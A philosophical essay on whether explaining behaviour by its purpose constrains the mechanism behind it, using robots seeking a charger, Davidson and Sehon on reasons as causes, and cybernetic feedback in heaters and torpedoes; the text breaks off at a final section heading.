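# Whether explaining an action by its purpose tells us anything about the mechanism that produces it

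## The question and the argument that purposes say nothing about mechanism

A purpose-based explanation accounts for a behaviour by what it is for. For example, a man walks to the station to catch a train, an eyelid shuts to keep grit out of the eye, and a robot rolls down a corridor to recharge its battery. People explain one another's behaviour this way all the time, and biologists and engineers do much the same with animals and machines.

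People have long asked how much such an explanation tells us about the inner workings of the man, the eyelid or the robot. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates grants that he could not sit in prison without his tendons, but complains that describing them doesn't explain why he is there. In *The Advancement of Learning*, Francis Bacon made the opposite complaint, that people who looked for purposes in nature had stopped looking for physical causes. Both men treated purpose and mechanism as separate matters. A stronger modern claim is that someone who knows only the purpose of a behaviour knows nothing about the mechanism behind it.

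Purpose-based explanations come in two kinds. A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) has the pattern "A did B in order to bring about G", and it need not mention any mental state. It can apply to an eyelid without supposing that the eyelid wants anything. An intentional explanation cites beliefs, desires or intentions, which are states about something. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) compares the two using the chicken that crossed the road. "In order to be on the other side" cites an outcome, which comes after the crossing and can also justify it. "Because it wanted to be on the other side" cites a state the chicken was in beforehand, so in that respect it resembles an ordinary causal explanation. According to the paper, the resemblance is incomplete because people judging the second explanation do not ask whether the wanting was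 a necessary condition that generated the crossing.

In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill reads several philosophical accounts of purposive action as descriptions of two different models of explanation, though most readers take the accounts to be rivals. He argues that neither model fits every case, so there are at least two kinds of purposive action. If he is right, a conclusion about teleological explanation may not apply to explanation by beliefs and desires.

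The word "form" can also mean two things, the form of the behaviour or the form of the mechanism, and the argument is about the second. The form of the behaviour is the pattern of movements or outputs, described without mentioning what it achieves. In a blink, the lid drops, stays shut for a moment and lifts. The form of the mechanism is the inner organisation that produces the pattern, meaning its parts, their states and how they affect one another. For the blink, that is a sensory nerve, a relay in the brainstem and a muscle. Each form can be observed without the other, since a film of a blink doesn't show the nerves, and an anatomist can trace the nerves in a dead specimen.

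### The argument in steps

1. Anyone who explains behaviour by its purpose cites a consequence of that behaviour.
2. Differently built mechanisms can bring about the same consequence.
3. So citing the consequence does not settle which mechanism is at work.

Philosophers call the possibility in step 2 multiple realisability. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, and roboticists have developed the argument in detail for their own subjects. Its logic is easiest to see, though, in a dispute about hearts that Cummins (1975) reconstructs in *Functional Analysis*.

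The philosopher Carl Hempel had asked whether the heartbeat's function of circulating the blood could explain why vertebrates have a heartbeat. He set the explanation out as a deduction. An organism is working adequately (W). It works adequately only if it meets some requirement n, here the supply of nutrients and the removal of waste (W → n). If it had trait i, here the heartbeat, it would meet n (i → n). Therefore it has trait i. The first two premises imply n, but n and i → n do not imply i, since some other trait might meet the requirement equally well.

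Strengthening the third premise to "it would meet n *only* if it had trait i" makes the deduction valid, but the premise is then false, because artificial pumps can keep a vertebrate's blood moving. Ernest Nagel nevertheless defended a version of this change, using the example of chlorophyll, which as far as anyone knew was necessary for photosynthesis in green plants. Restricting the premise to normal circumstances might make it true of hearts as well, but Cummins objects that the function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, and in normal circumstances the right one would manage without it. He concludes that "one cannot deduce hearts from circulation" and that at best one can deduce circulators.

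Hempel asked why an organ is present, whereas the question here is what produces a stretch of behaviour. In both cases, the inference goes from a job to the thing that does it, and it fails at the same step.

People draw three conclusions from the argument, often without separating them:

- (a) A purpose does not fix one mechanism.
- (b) A purpose does not narrow the range of possible mechanisms at all.
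- (c) A purpose does not explain the behaviour.

The three steps support only (a). Supporting (b) would require showing that *every* mechanism can bring about the consequence, but step 2 is only the claim that more than one can. Supporting (c) would require a further premise about what it takes to explain something.

### Three robots and a charger

Suppose three robots with low batteries start at one end of a straight corridor ten metres long. A charger against the wall at the other end gives out an infrared signal.

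The first robot follows a stored list of moves, driving forward ten metres and then stopping. The second has an infrared sensor on each side of its front, and its only rule is to turn towards the stronger reading and keep rolling until it touches the charger. The third has a map with the charger marked at the end wall, and it computes a route from its own position to the mark. As it drives, it uses a range scanner to correct the position of the walls on the map, and the mark moves with the end wall. It does not use the infrared signal.

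In the plain corridor, all three roll straight ahead and dock. The runs would look the same on film, so even the form of the behaviour is the same, and "it went down the corridor in order to recharge" fits each run equally well. Someone could then interfere in one of three ways: move the charger to the side wall halfway along without changing the map, tape over the signal, or rebuild the corridor so that the end wall and the charger are five metres further back.

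| Situation | Stored list | Steering by the signal | Planning on a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain corridor | reaches charger | reaches charger | reaches charger |
| Charger moved, map unchanged | drives past | reaches charger | drives past |
| Signal blocked | reaches charger | fails to find it | reaches charger |
| Corridor lengthened | stops short | reaches charger | reaches charger |

Telling all three robots apart takes two tests, one that blocks the signal and one that lengthens the corridor. The list robot can handle the blocked signal but not the longer corridor, the signal robot can handle the longer corridor but not the blocked signal, and the map robot can handle both.

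Bayes' rule gives an exact sense in which success in the plain corridor is uninformative. Write M₁ and M₂ for two candidate mechanisms and G for the observed success. Then

P(M₁ | G) / P(M₂ | G) = [P(G | M₁) / P(G | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)].

All three robots are almost certain to succeed in the plain corridor, so the first factor on the right is about 1 for any two of them, and seeing the success barely changes the odds between them. But the factor is large when any of them is compared with a robot that turns at random, so the same success is strong evidence against the random robot. Therefore (a) is true of the corridor and (b) is false.

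An explanation by purpose also rules out more mechanisms when the speaker means it to cover more circumstances. If "in order to reach the charger" describes only a single run, it is compatible with all three designs. But people often also mean that the robot would still have reached the charger if the corridor had been longer, which rules out the stored list. If they also mean that it would have got there without the signal, only the map robot remains.

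More than one design always remains possible. An engineer could give a robot two stored lists and a sensor that measures the corridor and picks between them. That robot would match the map robot on every row of the table, but it would fail in a corridor of thirteen metres. *Behavior versus structure*, an online note on what makes a system an agent, makes the general point mathematically. Behaviour is a set of input-output pairs, and structure is how the pairs are produced. The expressions *x* + *x* and 2*x* give the same pairs, and so do the sorting procedures quicksort and bubblesort. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms. If two mechanisms agree on all inputs, comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart, although timing them might. The robots are an easier case, because they agree only on the inputs that have been tried. The note is about AI systems, where the untried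 inputs are worrying because structure determines what a system will do on them, and good conduct on a sample of inputs need not generalise.

### Narrowing and explaining

Biologists assume that (b) is false whenever they infer what performs a function from the function itself. Cummins, who firmly accepts (a), considers it legitimate to infer chlorophyll from photosynthesis, or nerve tissue from coordinated activity. He calls this inference to the best explanation. Chlorophyll is part of the best available explanation of photosynthesis, so a plant that photosynthesises very probably contains it. The inference also requires considerable knowledge of what else in nature could do the same job, and we may have little of that knowledge for a newly discovered organism or an unfamiliar machine.

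*Folk-Psychological Explanations* offers a different kind of evidence against (b). When a chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, it is natural to suppose that the animal wants the fly and thinks that this is the way to get it. Suppose we then discover that one simple physical mechanism controls the whole performance, making the tongue's movement depend on how near the fly is and its direction on where the fly is. The essay argues that thoughtful people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and take the discovery as evidence that the explanation by wanting and thinking was wrong. If that explanation had placed no restriction on the mechanism, no discovery about the mechanism could count against it. However, the example relies on a claim about how people would react, and someone who holds (b) can reply that the reaction is a mistake. The example also concerns only intentional explanations,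 since the discovery doesn't count against the claim that the tongue shoots out in order to catch flies.

On (c), Cummins largely agrees with the sceptic, at least about organs. In his view, what hearts do is causally irrelevant to their presence. Explaining the heart's presence by its function is like explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow. One can work out the height from the shadow, but the shadow is not why the building is that high. The heartbeat does explain circulation, which is the behaviour of the larger system that contains the heart.

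Cummins makes an exception for things that someone put in place deliberately. We can explain why a sundial has an upright by saying that it casts a shadow which tells the time, because its maker put it there for that reason. He then imagines that the "sundial" is really a stone fragment that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic. Local people have told the time by it for centuries, but that doesn't explain why it is there. The list robot resembles the genuine sundial. Its programmer chose ten metres because the charger stood there, so "in order to recharge" does explain why the robot drives down the corridor, even though nothing inside it refers to a charger.

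Many biologists and philosophers would object that natural selection can take the place of the maker, since hearts exist now because earlier hearts pumped blood and their owners left offspring. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that Hempel's difficulty remains, because a history of selection for pumping does not explain why this particular pump spread rather than an equivalent one. The paper proposes pairing an explanation of what a trait is good for with a separate explanation of its design, and concedes that functions then explain much less.

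Neither result establishes (c) for behaviour in general. Whether a purpose is enough to explain an action depends a good deal on the question. "To recharge" is a fair answer to why the robot went to the charger and not to the lift, but an explanation of why it stopped five metres short in the longer corridor has to mention the list.

### Marr's levels of description

In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, David Marr (1976) proposed a way to keep such questions apart in the study of vision. He listed four "nearly independent" levels at which one has to understand a nervous system. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* describes the better-known later version, which has three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representation it uses, such as decimal or binary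 numerals. The implementation level covers the physical material.

Marr used a cash register as an example. It adds because addition fits the rules of shopping: the total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the till or on how the customer sorts them into piles, and buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing. Conditions like these determine that the machine should add, but not whether it should work in decimal or binary. The procedure also doesn't determine the physical material, since a child with a pencil and a circuit in a till may both add from right to left and carry digits.

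A purpose belongs at Marr's top level, although "in order to recharge" is much vaguer than a specification of addition. The form of the mechanism covers the other two levels, so (a) applies twice, once between task and procedure and once between procedure and material. The three robots differ in procedure, but two signal robots could share a procedure and differ in material if one had its sensors wired directly to its motors and the other ran a program on a chip.

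Marr's scheme does not support (b), because its levels are only *nearly* independent. In the 1976 paper, the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and what is available to carry it out, so knowing the problem gives some evidence about the algorithm. Marr also thought that experiments could tell algorithms apart, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. The corridor tests work on the same principle. Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for stereo vision as a model of the brain, largely because of experiments on human perception, but kept their account of the task.

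### Outcome-directed and goal-directed behaviour

A distinction from Nicholas Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, casts doubt on step 1 of the argument, the claim that a purpose-based explanation cites a consequence. Shea observes that AI researchers often take agency to be simply the capacity to pursue and achieve goals, which can mean two things. Behaviour is outcome-directed if it reliably reaches an outcome, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. It is goal-directed if an inner representation of the outcome produces it by playing a part in the choice of what to do.

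In the plain corridor all three robots are outcome-directed, but only the map robot is goal-directed in any clear sense, because only it contains something that represents the charger's location and is used to compute a route. We can test this by moving the charger's mark on the map to the side wall, without moving the charger, and seeing whether the robot heads for the side wall. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests by intervention, to distinguish organisms and AI systems that merely appear to have goals from those whose mechanisms store information about their goals. The signal robot is harder to classify, because one might say that its sensor readings represent the direction of the charger. Shea allows for such cases, holding that goal-directedness comes in different degrees or varieties depending on how sophisticated the processing of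 representations is.

An inner goal does not guarantee a reached outcome, either. If the map robot had a second goal of keeping away from people, and its priority switched between the two goals every few seconds while someone stood by the charger, it would plan well at each moment but move back and forth until its battery died. In a summary of his paper from April 2026, Shea points out that accounts of agency based purely on behaviour rule out such a system from the start, because on these accounts a system has goals only if its actions form a coherent pattern. Many of these accounts draw on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Accounts based on real inner representations have to add coherence as a separate requirement.

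If a purpose-based explanation claims only that behaviour is outcome-directed, step 1 is correct, and anything we learn from it about the mechanism has to come from the range of circumstances in which the outcome still occurs. If it claims that the behaviour is goal-directed, step 1 leaves out the part of the explanation that is about the mechanism, which is the claim that the mechanism contains a representation of the outcome and uses it. Many designs would still satisfy that claim, as functionalists would expect, since they take a mental state to be whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and outputs. But on this reading "it drove down the corridor in order to recharge" would be false of the list robot, and anyone could find that out by reading its program.

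## A person who goes to the kitchen for wine: whether reasons are causes

We constantly say what other people are trying to do, usually with confidence, even though we can't inspect them the way an engineer can read a robot's program to see whether the charger plays any part in it. Frederick Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, which discusses the philosopher Scott Sehon's work, gives the example of Joan, who goes to the kitchen to get a glass of wine. We could explain her walk teleologically, by saying that she went in order to get the wine, or intentionally, by saying that she went because she wanted it. Neither explanation obviously commits us to anything about what went on inside her before she got up.

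Around 1960 most philosophers of action denied that reasons were causes. Many of them took the relation between a reason and an action to be logical, according to a review of *Reasons and Causes* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), changed the most minds.

### The argument from two reasons

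For Davidson, a primary reason is a pair of states: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. Joan favours doing things that get her wine, and she believes that going to the kitchen is one of them. The attitude may be a lasting principle or a passing whim, and a person can have it without judging the action to be a good idea. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint who never thinks it worth doing.

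Now suppose that Joan also wants to get away from a guest who is telling a very long story in her living room, and that she knows nobody is in the kitchen. She has two reasons to walk to the kitchen, but she might still have gone only for the wine. Both reasons justify the walk, so justification can't distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had. Davidson argues that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act.

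Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. One of them, A. I. Melden, used the example of a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. Once we know the rules of the road, we understand that he is signalling. Davidson agrees that this helps us understand the action, but he thinks it leaves the same gap. The driver could know that he ought to signal but raise his arm to wave to someone on the pavement.

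Davidson says the best argument for a causal view is that nothing else promises to explain the link between reasons and actions. If someone finds another way to tell Joan's two reasons apart, the causal view loses much of its support.

### What the causal claim leaves open

If Joan's desire for wine caused her walk, then something inside her caused it, but this tells us very little about the mechanism. Davidson's reply to an objection about laws shows why. The objection is that causes come with laws, and no law connects wanting wine with walking to kitchens. Davidson accepts that there are no precise laws about reasons and actions, but argues that one event can cause another as long as *some* law covers the two events under *some* description, even if we don't know what the law is.

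He illustrates this with a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. It would be absurd to look for a law linking events reported on those pages, and nearly as absurd to look for one linking hurricanes and catastrophes. The precise laws of the weather use other concepts. Likewise, the law that covers Joan's walk may be stated in neurological, chemical or physical terms. We can know that her desire caused her walk without knowing anything about her nerve cells, just as we can know that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows break which windows.

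Davidson also compares desires with solubility. Saying that something dissolved because it was soluble explains a little, since water would not have dissolved it otherwise. Describing its crystalline structure would explain far more. A desire is more than a tendency to do one thing, because it also shows in feelings and other actions. But explaining an action by a desire still leaves out the underlying structure that produces the action, just as citing solubility leaves out the crystalline structure.

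### The climber who lets go

The standing difficulty for the causal view is that a reason can cause the action it supports without being the reason for which the person acted. Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hands slacken, and the other man falls. The want and the belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

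So the causal theorist has to add that the reasons must cause the action "in the right way". When Davidson wrote the 1963 essay, he believed he could say what the right way was without circularity. Ten years later he despaired of doing so.

Others have kept looking for a causal condition that works. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, describes a proposal by Alfred Mele, who imagines people with a brain filter that stops any muscle command caused by nervousness. A climber with such a filter would have kept his grip. Löhrer objects that nervousness often accompanies intentional action, and that an athlete or exam candidate may do their best only because they are nervous. The objection shows that nervousness is the wrong thing to filter out, but not that every other causal condition would fail.

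Löhrer also suspects that the idea of a deviant chain already depends on purposes, because a chain of events can only deviate from a course that someone intended or expected. Huoranszki (2023), in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, similarly argues that we cannot make sense of the "appropriate sort" of chain without mentioning what the action was for. If they are right, nobody can define acting for a purpose in purely causal terms. Davidson could accept that, because he says his account does not define acting with an intention. He claims only that such action involves nothing beyond attitudes, beliefs, actions and the relations between them, so there is no need for a mysterious act of will.

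If someone says the climber let go in order to save himself, and we then learn that his hands slackened from fright, we withdraw the explanation. So on the causal view, explaining an action by its purpose restricts the mechanism by which the reason can cause the movement, though nobody has managed to state the restriction in general terms.

### Sehon's alternative

Sehon (2000), in *An argument against the causal theory of action explanation*, attacks the causal view directly:

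1. Beliefs can causally explain behaviour only if they are brain states.
2. Beliefs are not brain states.
3. So beliefs do not causally explain behaviour.

Since we do explain behaviour by people's beliefs, he concludes that these explanations must be teleological rather than causal. He developed this position, which he calls teleological realism, in a 2005 book of that name.

Stoutland sets out the book's case for the first premise. Physiologists will eventually be able to give a complete history of Joan's bodily movements, from a stimulus through her brain and nerves to her legs. A belief could cause the movements only by being one of the brain states in that history. For the second premise, Sehon argues that beliefs neither reduce to brain states nor are identical with them case by case. He also stresses that we attribute beliefs partly by a norm. Many sets of beliefs and desires could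 fit what Joan does, and an observer chooses the set that makes her most rational. Physicists and physiologists have no such norm for describing what they study.

In Sehon's view, someone who says that Joan went to get wine is stating the goal of her behaviour and is not trying to say what caused it. What caused it is a question for neuroscientists. The explanation is therefore not defective for leaving out the mechanism.

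Two principles guide the search for the right state of affairs:

- **R-1:** Agents act in ways that suit their goals, given their circumstances, what they are in a position to know, and their other intentional states.
- **R-2:** Agents have goals that are of value, given the same three things.

The observer looks for a goal that the behaviour serves well and that is worth having from the agent's position, while keeping the whole picture of the person as rational as possible. Löhrer gives the case of Sally, who presses a key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper just before she has to submit it. Pressing the key was an excellent way to delete the file. But the paper mattered to her and she isn't impulsive, so supposing that she wanted to delete it would make her seem much less rational than she has otherwise proved. It makes more sense to suppose that she was trying to save it.

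Sehon also uses the principles to decide which things are agents. He counts cats as agents because we can understand being fed or let outside as valuable to a cat. He excludes wasps and heat-seeking missiles because he thinks we can fully explain their apparently purposive behaviour in causal terms.

### Which reason did Joan act on?

To answer Davidson's challenge, Sehon has to distinguish going to the kitchen for wine from going there to escape, without mentioning causes. He asks what the agent would have done if things had been different, an approach also found elsewhere, including in Jonathan Bennett's account of goals. Suppose that the bottle had been on the table next to the talkative guest, and that Joan knew it. If she was after the wine, she would have gone to the table, but if she wanted to escape, she would still have gone to the kitchen. Or suppose that the guest had already left.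 Joan would still have gone to the kitchen if she was after the wine, but not if she wanted to escape.

Sehon's method gives the right answer even for the climber. Suppose he could have got rid of the weight only by cutting the rope. A man who meant to save himself would have reached for his knife, while a man unnerved by the thought would have trembled and cut nothing. Sehon can tell these cases apart without describing how the climber's thoughts led to the movement of his hands.

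This works about as well as any method could for finding out why Joan went. But Davidson was also asking what it *is* for one reason to be the reason she acted on, and we can also ask why Joan would have gone to the table. A causal theorist says that her desire for wine would have moved her there. Sehon says that she was directing her behaviour at the wine, and treats this as a basic fact with no underlying causal story. Löhrer, who has defended this position with Sehon, considers the result a stalemate. He adds that causal theorists are no better placed in practice, because they cannot watch the chain of events from Joan's brain to her legs and have to rely on the same evidence as everyone else.

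Causal theorists have an advantage in one rare case, which Löhrer raises. Two goals might fit everything about an agent equally well, including everything she would have done in other circumstances. Neither side could then say which goal she acted on. But a causal theorist can still maintain that the answer lies in her brain, where someone might one day find it. Sehon would have to say either that there is no answer or that there is a further fact about her purpose that no evidence bears on.

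Stoutland's most damaging criticism is that Sehon's claims about what would have happened in other circumstances are themselves causal. Sehon argues that if Joan went to the kitchen in order to get wine, she would not have gone without that *goal*, whereas if her desire for wine caused her to go, she would not have gone without that *desire*. He infers from this difference that the first claim is not causal. Stoutland replies that the two claims differ only because having a goal is different from having a desire. He thinks both are causal because each is about what would not have happened if something else had not been so.

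This is a little too quick. If a man had not died, his wife would not have become a widow, but his death doesn't cause her to be a widow in the way that an illness causes a death, because the two are the same event under different descriptions. Joan's goal and the movement of her legs are not related in this way, since one can exist without the other. When two such things reliably depend on each other, we normally look for a causal connection, so Sehon needs to explain why this case is different.

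In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru grants that Sehon has met Davidson's original challenge, but asks why people so regularly do what they have reason to do. If reasons cause actions, this regularity is no more surprising than storms following storm clouds, but if they don't, it looks like a staggering coincidence. Capraru claims only to have moved the burden of proof, not to have refuted Sehon. But Sehon has little to offer in reply. According to Stoutland, he accepts as a "brute, irreducible fact" that the principles of rationality hold of human beings, and concedes that a theory which derived them from physical science would be better, other things being equal.

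### Reasons as causes without brain states

Stoutland agrees with Sehon that explanations by reasons will never reduce to physical science, but he thinks many of them are causal. He does not return to Davidson's position, though. On his account, a causal explanation makes it intelligible why an event happened when it otherwise would not have, and it can do this without a law. For example, Klaus gives money to a beggar because he takes her to be poor. Her apparent need is enough to produce the gift on this occasion, but it doesn't follow that he would give again tomorrow in the same circumstances.

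This gives Stoutland a way to resist the argument about brain states. We always explain an event under some description. When something drops from a high window, a physicist can explain the event as an object's fall, but not as someone's jumping. Similarly, a complete physiological history would explain the movements of Joan's limbs but leave room for a different kind of causal explanation of her going to fetch wine. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had argued that nothing can have two complete and independent explanations. Stoutland replies that these two explanations answer different questions. His distinction between descriptions does not fully settle what Joan's reason contributes if her nerves and muscles were enough to carry her to the kitchen.

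He also doubts that a goal lies behind every intentional action. A man may wave at a friend across the street because the friend waved at him, or swim in the morning because he enjoys it. Inventing a further goal in either case would distort what happened. The description of an action often already includes what the agent was trying to do, before we explain why he did it. When we say "he was waving", we already say what he meant by moving his arm. Why he waved is a separate question, and the answer might be teleological (to stop a taxi) or not (his friend had waved). If this is right, "what for?" is only one of the questions we can ask about an action, and a theory built on it is incomplete.

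### Could the same causes fit two purposes?

The argument about mechanism started from the fact that one purpose is compatible with many mechanisms. G. F. Schueler, in *Interpretative Explanations*, defends something close to the converse, that the causal facts may leave the purpose open. He borrows a comic routine in which Andy Griffith describes a college football game as if he had no idea what it was. In his telling, two groups in colourful costumes hold short meetings in a cow pasture, line up and shout their conclusions at each other, and then fight until men in striped shirts separate them.

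Schueler imagines a cleaned-up version in which the observer gets every movement and sound right but still takes the game for a ritual debate. This observer and a football fan agree about all the underlying events and which caused which, yet the observer is mistaken about what the players are doing. Schueler argues that what makes the fan right therefore cannot be a causal fact. He contrasts this with two theories about a dot on a radar screen, that it is a rocket and that it is a bird. The next few sightings will count against one of them. New observations can't settle what people are doing in the same way, because interpretations of their actions are not definite enough about the underlying events.

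One might object that a difference in purpose must rest on some difference in the underlying facts. Schueler accepts a version of this principle, agreeing that two games could not match in every underlying respect if only one of them were football. But he is discussing two accounts of a single game, which he compares to the opinions of two judges who agree on every fact of a case but disagree about whether the defendant acted unfairly.

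The argument depends on how much we include among the underlying facts. Schueler mentions such things as movements and sounds. If we also include what goes on in the players' heads, a causal theorist will say that a quarterback calling a play is in a different state from a speaker citing a text, and that the difference would become apparent if someone changed the rules of football overnight. Schueler finds it plausible that both interpretations could fit all the causal facts, but he admits that he is only assuming this at first, and the assumption is much easier to accept for movements and sounds than for what happens in brains.

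### Whether people think about beliefs at all

Some psychologists and philosophers, including Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler, have proposed that we seldom think about mental states when we explain what someone is doing. Instead, we normally cite facts and worthwhile goals. For example, we say that the wine is in the kitchen and that wine would be nice. Their evidence comes mainly from young children. In a standard experiment, a person puts an object in one box and leaves, and someone else moves it to a second box. When asked where the person will look on returning, three-year-olds consistently choose the second box. On this theory, they choose it because the person has good reason to look there.

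Peters (2019), in *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action*, doubts that adults explain actions by citing facts without attributing beliefs. He tests this by adding a denial of belief to such explanations. "She is running towards the train because that's the way to catch it" is a good explanation, but it becomes very odd if we add "but she doesn't believe it". "Joan went to the kitchen because the wine was there, but she didn't believe it was there" is odd in the same way. Peters concludes that people who mention only facts are tacitly attributing beliefs as well.

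Peters also draws on studies by Bertram Malle, Joshua Knobe and colleagues, who collected over 6,000 explanations from more than 700 people. On average, Malle's group classed 80 per cent of people's explanations of their own behaviour, and 60 per cent of their explanations of other people's, as citing beliefs or desires. But the group included statements such as "Jane called her husband because she was late for dinner", which mention no mental state, and these were more common than statements that do. So the percentages support Peters only if his test shows what he thinks it does.

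Another finding, which depends less directly on that test, is that people explained their own actions differently from other people's. The difference remained even when they knew the other person well, although one part of it nearly disappeared when they wanted to present that person in a good light. This casts some doubt on the claim that we treat others as acting for the same publicly available reasons as ourselves.

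None of this counts directly against Sehon, who is not the target of Peters's paper. Sehon's first principle refers to what agents know and to their intentional states, so he expects beliefs to matter. The oddity of the sentence about Joan shows that we take her to have a belief about the wine, but not that we take the belief to be a cause.

### What each side can say about mechanism

Davidson and Sehon both accept conclusion (a), that an action's purpose does not determine which mechanism produces it. Davidson holds that the law behind Joan's walk could be of almost any kind, while Sehon leaves the mechanism to a different science.

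Davidson and Sehon seem to disagree about (b), the claim that a purpose does not narrow the range of mechanisms at all. Davidson has to reject it, because on his view something in Joan must amount to her wanting the wine, and it must lead to her walk in an acceptable way. Sehon's own test makes (b) hard for him to maintain, even though he holds that the explanation isn't about mechanism. A woman built like the robot with the stored list, to take twelve steps towards the kitchen at nine o'clock, would not have gone to the table for the bottle, so by Sehon's standard she did not go to the kitchen for the wine. His explanation therefore rules out some mechanisms, although it doesn't describe the one that produced the walk.

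The disagreement matters because it affects how far a purposive explanation restricts the mechanism. A causal theorist who takes attitudes to be inner representations will require a representation of the goal that helps to produce the action, which is what makes behaviour goal-directed in Shea's sense. Huoranszki thinks this requirement is too strong. He believes that spiders and bees act intentionally, and finds it incredible that they must therefore have prior representations of what they are going to do. On his view, Joan's behaviour could be purposive without any such representation helping to produce it.

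Both sides deny (c), the claim that a purpose does not explain the behaviour, but Davidson is better placed to do so. He can say that the purpose explains Joan's walk because it identifies a cause, even if we learn little from it about how that cause works. Sehon has to maintain that we can understand why she went without knowing anything about what produced the walk. A sceptic can grant that we then know the aim of her walk, but use Capraru's question to doubt that we know why it happened.

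## A thermostat and a homing torpedo: purpose as feedback

Sehon did not count heat-seeking missiles as agents, but more than half a century earlier *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) had counted a similar weapon, a target-seeking torpedo, among the machines that are purposeful in themselves. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the general study of control in machines and living things. If its account of purpose is right, anyone who calls a behaviour purposeful in the full sense is also making a claim about what produces it.

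### From behaviour to feedback

The paper defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then sorts it in steps. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed at a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the thing has a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For the torpedo, that would be contact with a ship.

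The paper next divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal steer it along the way. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses could hardly get from its eye to its brain and then its muscles in time to correct the movement. The strike is purposeful, but the paper calls purposeful behaviour "teleological" only when feedback steers it. Some teleological behaviour also involves prediction. An amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target.

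Rosenblueth and colleagues insist that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, though they admit that the phrase "may interpret", which makes purpose sound like a matter of taste, is vague. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth without choosing which muscles to use. They also don't think that every machine has a purpose. People design roulette wheels to have none, and although a clock is useful to its owner, its hands don't move towards any final condition.

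They mean negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the thing does next, so as to reduce that distance. (Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the original signal instead of correcting it.) The principle is much older than torpedoes. *The Things We Do* gives the example of the water clock of Ktesibios, which kept a vessel filled to a constant level much as a modern flush toilet does.

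### Three heaters and an open window

Suppose that a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the street. On an ordinary day the street is at 5 °C, so it takes 1,500 watts to hold the room at 20 °C. The room has a heater that can give up to 4,000 watts, and any of these devices could run it:

- An on-off controller turns the heater fully on when the room cools to 19 °C and off when it warms to 21 °C.
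- A proportional controller supplies 1,500 watts at 20 °C, with 2,000 watts more for each degree below that and 2,000 less for each degree above.
- A timer runs the heater at full power for three minutes in every eight, which averages 1,500 watts. It measures nothing but time.

All three hold the room near 20 °C. Then someone opens a window, and the room starts losing 200 watts per degree. It now takes 3,000 watts to stay at 20 °C. The on-off controller simply keeps the heater on for about three-quarters of the time instead of three-eighths. With the proportional controller, the temperature *T* settles where the heat supplied equals the heat lost:

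1,500 + 2,000 × (20 − *T*) = 200 × (*T* − 5)

This gives a temperature of about 19.3 °C. The timer still supplies 1,500 watts, which now keeps the room only 7.5 degrees warmer than the street, so the temperature falls to 12.5 °C.

A device can cope with the open window without a feedback loop, much as the robot with two stored lists coped with the longer corridor. An engineer could fit the window frame with a switch that makes the timer run the heater for six minutes in every eight whenever the window is open. This would supply the 3,000 watts needed. On a colder night the room would need more heat, but the timer would keep to the same schedule, whereas a thermostat would run the heater for longer.

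| Device | Ordinary day | Window open | Window shut, −5 °C outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off controller | 19–21 °C | 19–21 °C | 19–21 °C |
| Proportional controller | 20 °C | 19.3 °C | 19.5 °C |
| Timer | 20 °C | 12.5 °C | 10 °C |
| Timer with window switch | 20 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |

The proportional controller never quite gets the room back to 20 °C, because it calls for extra heat only while the room is too cold. A stronger response would bring the room closer, but if the thermometer lags behind the heater, a strong response can overshoot and then overcorrect. The 1943 paper describes a machine that chases a moving light and swings further past it each time until it misses altogether. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts how Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people do the same, and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to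 the cerebellum. A patient can seem normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. The likeness led the three authors to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Describing the behaviour by its goal, and observing how it went wrong, produced a hypothesis about the mechanism that physiologists could test.

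### How much the loop says about the mechanism

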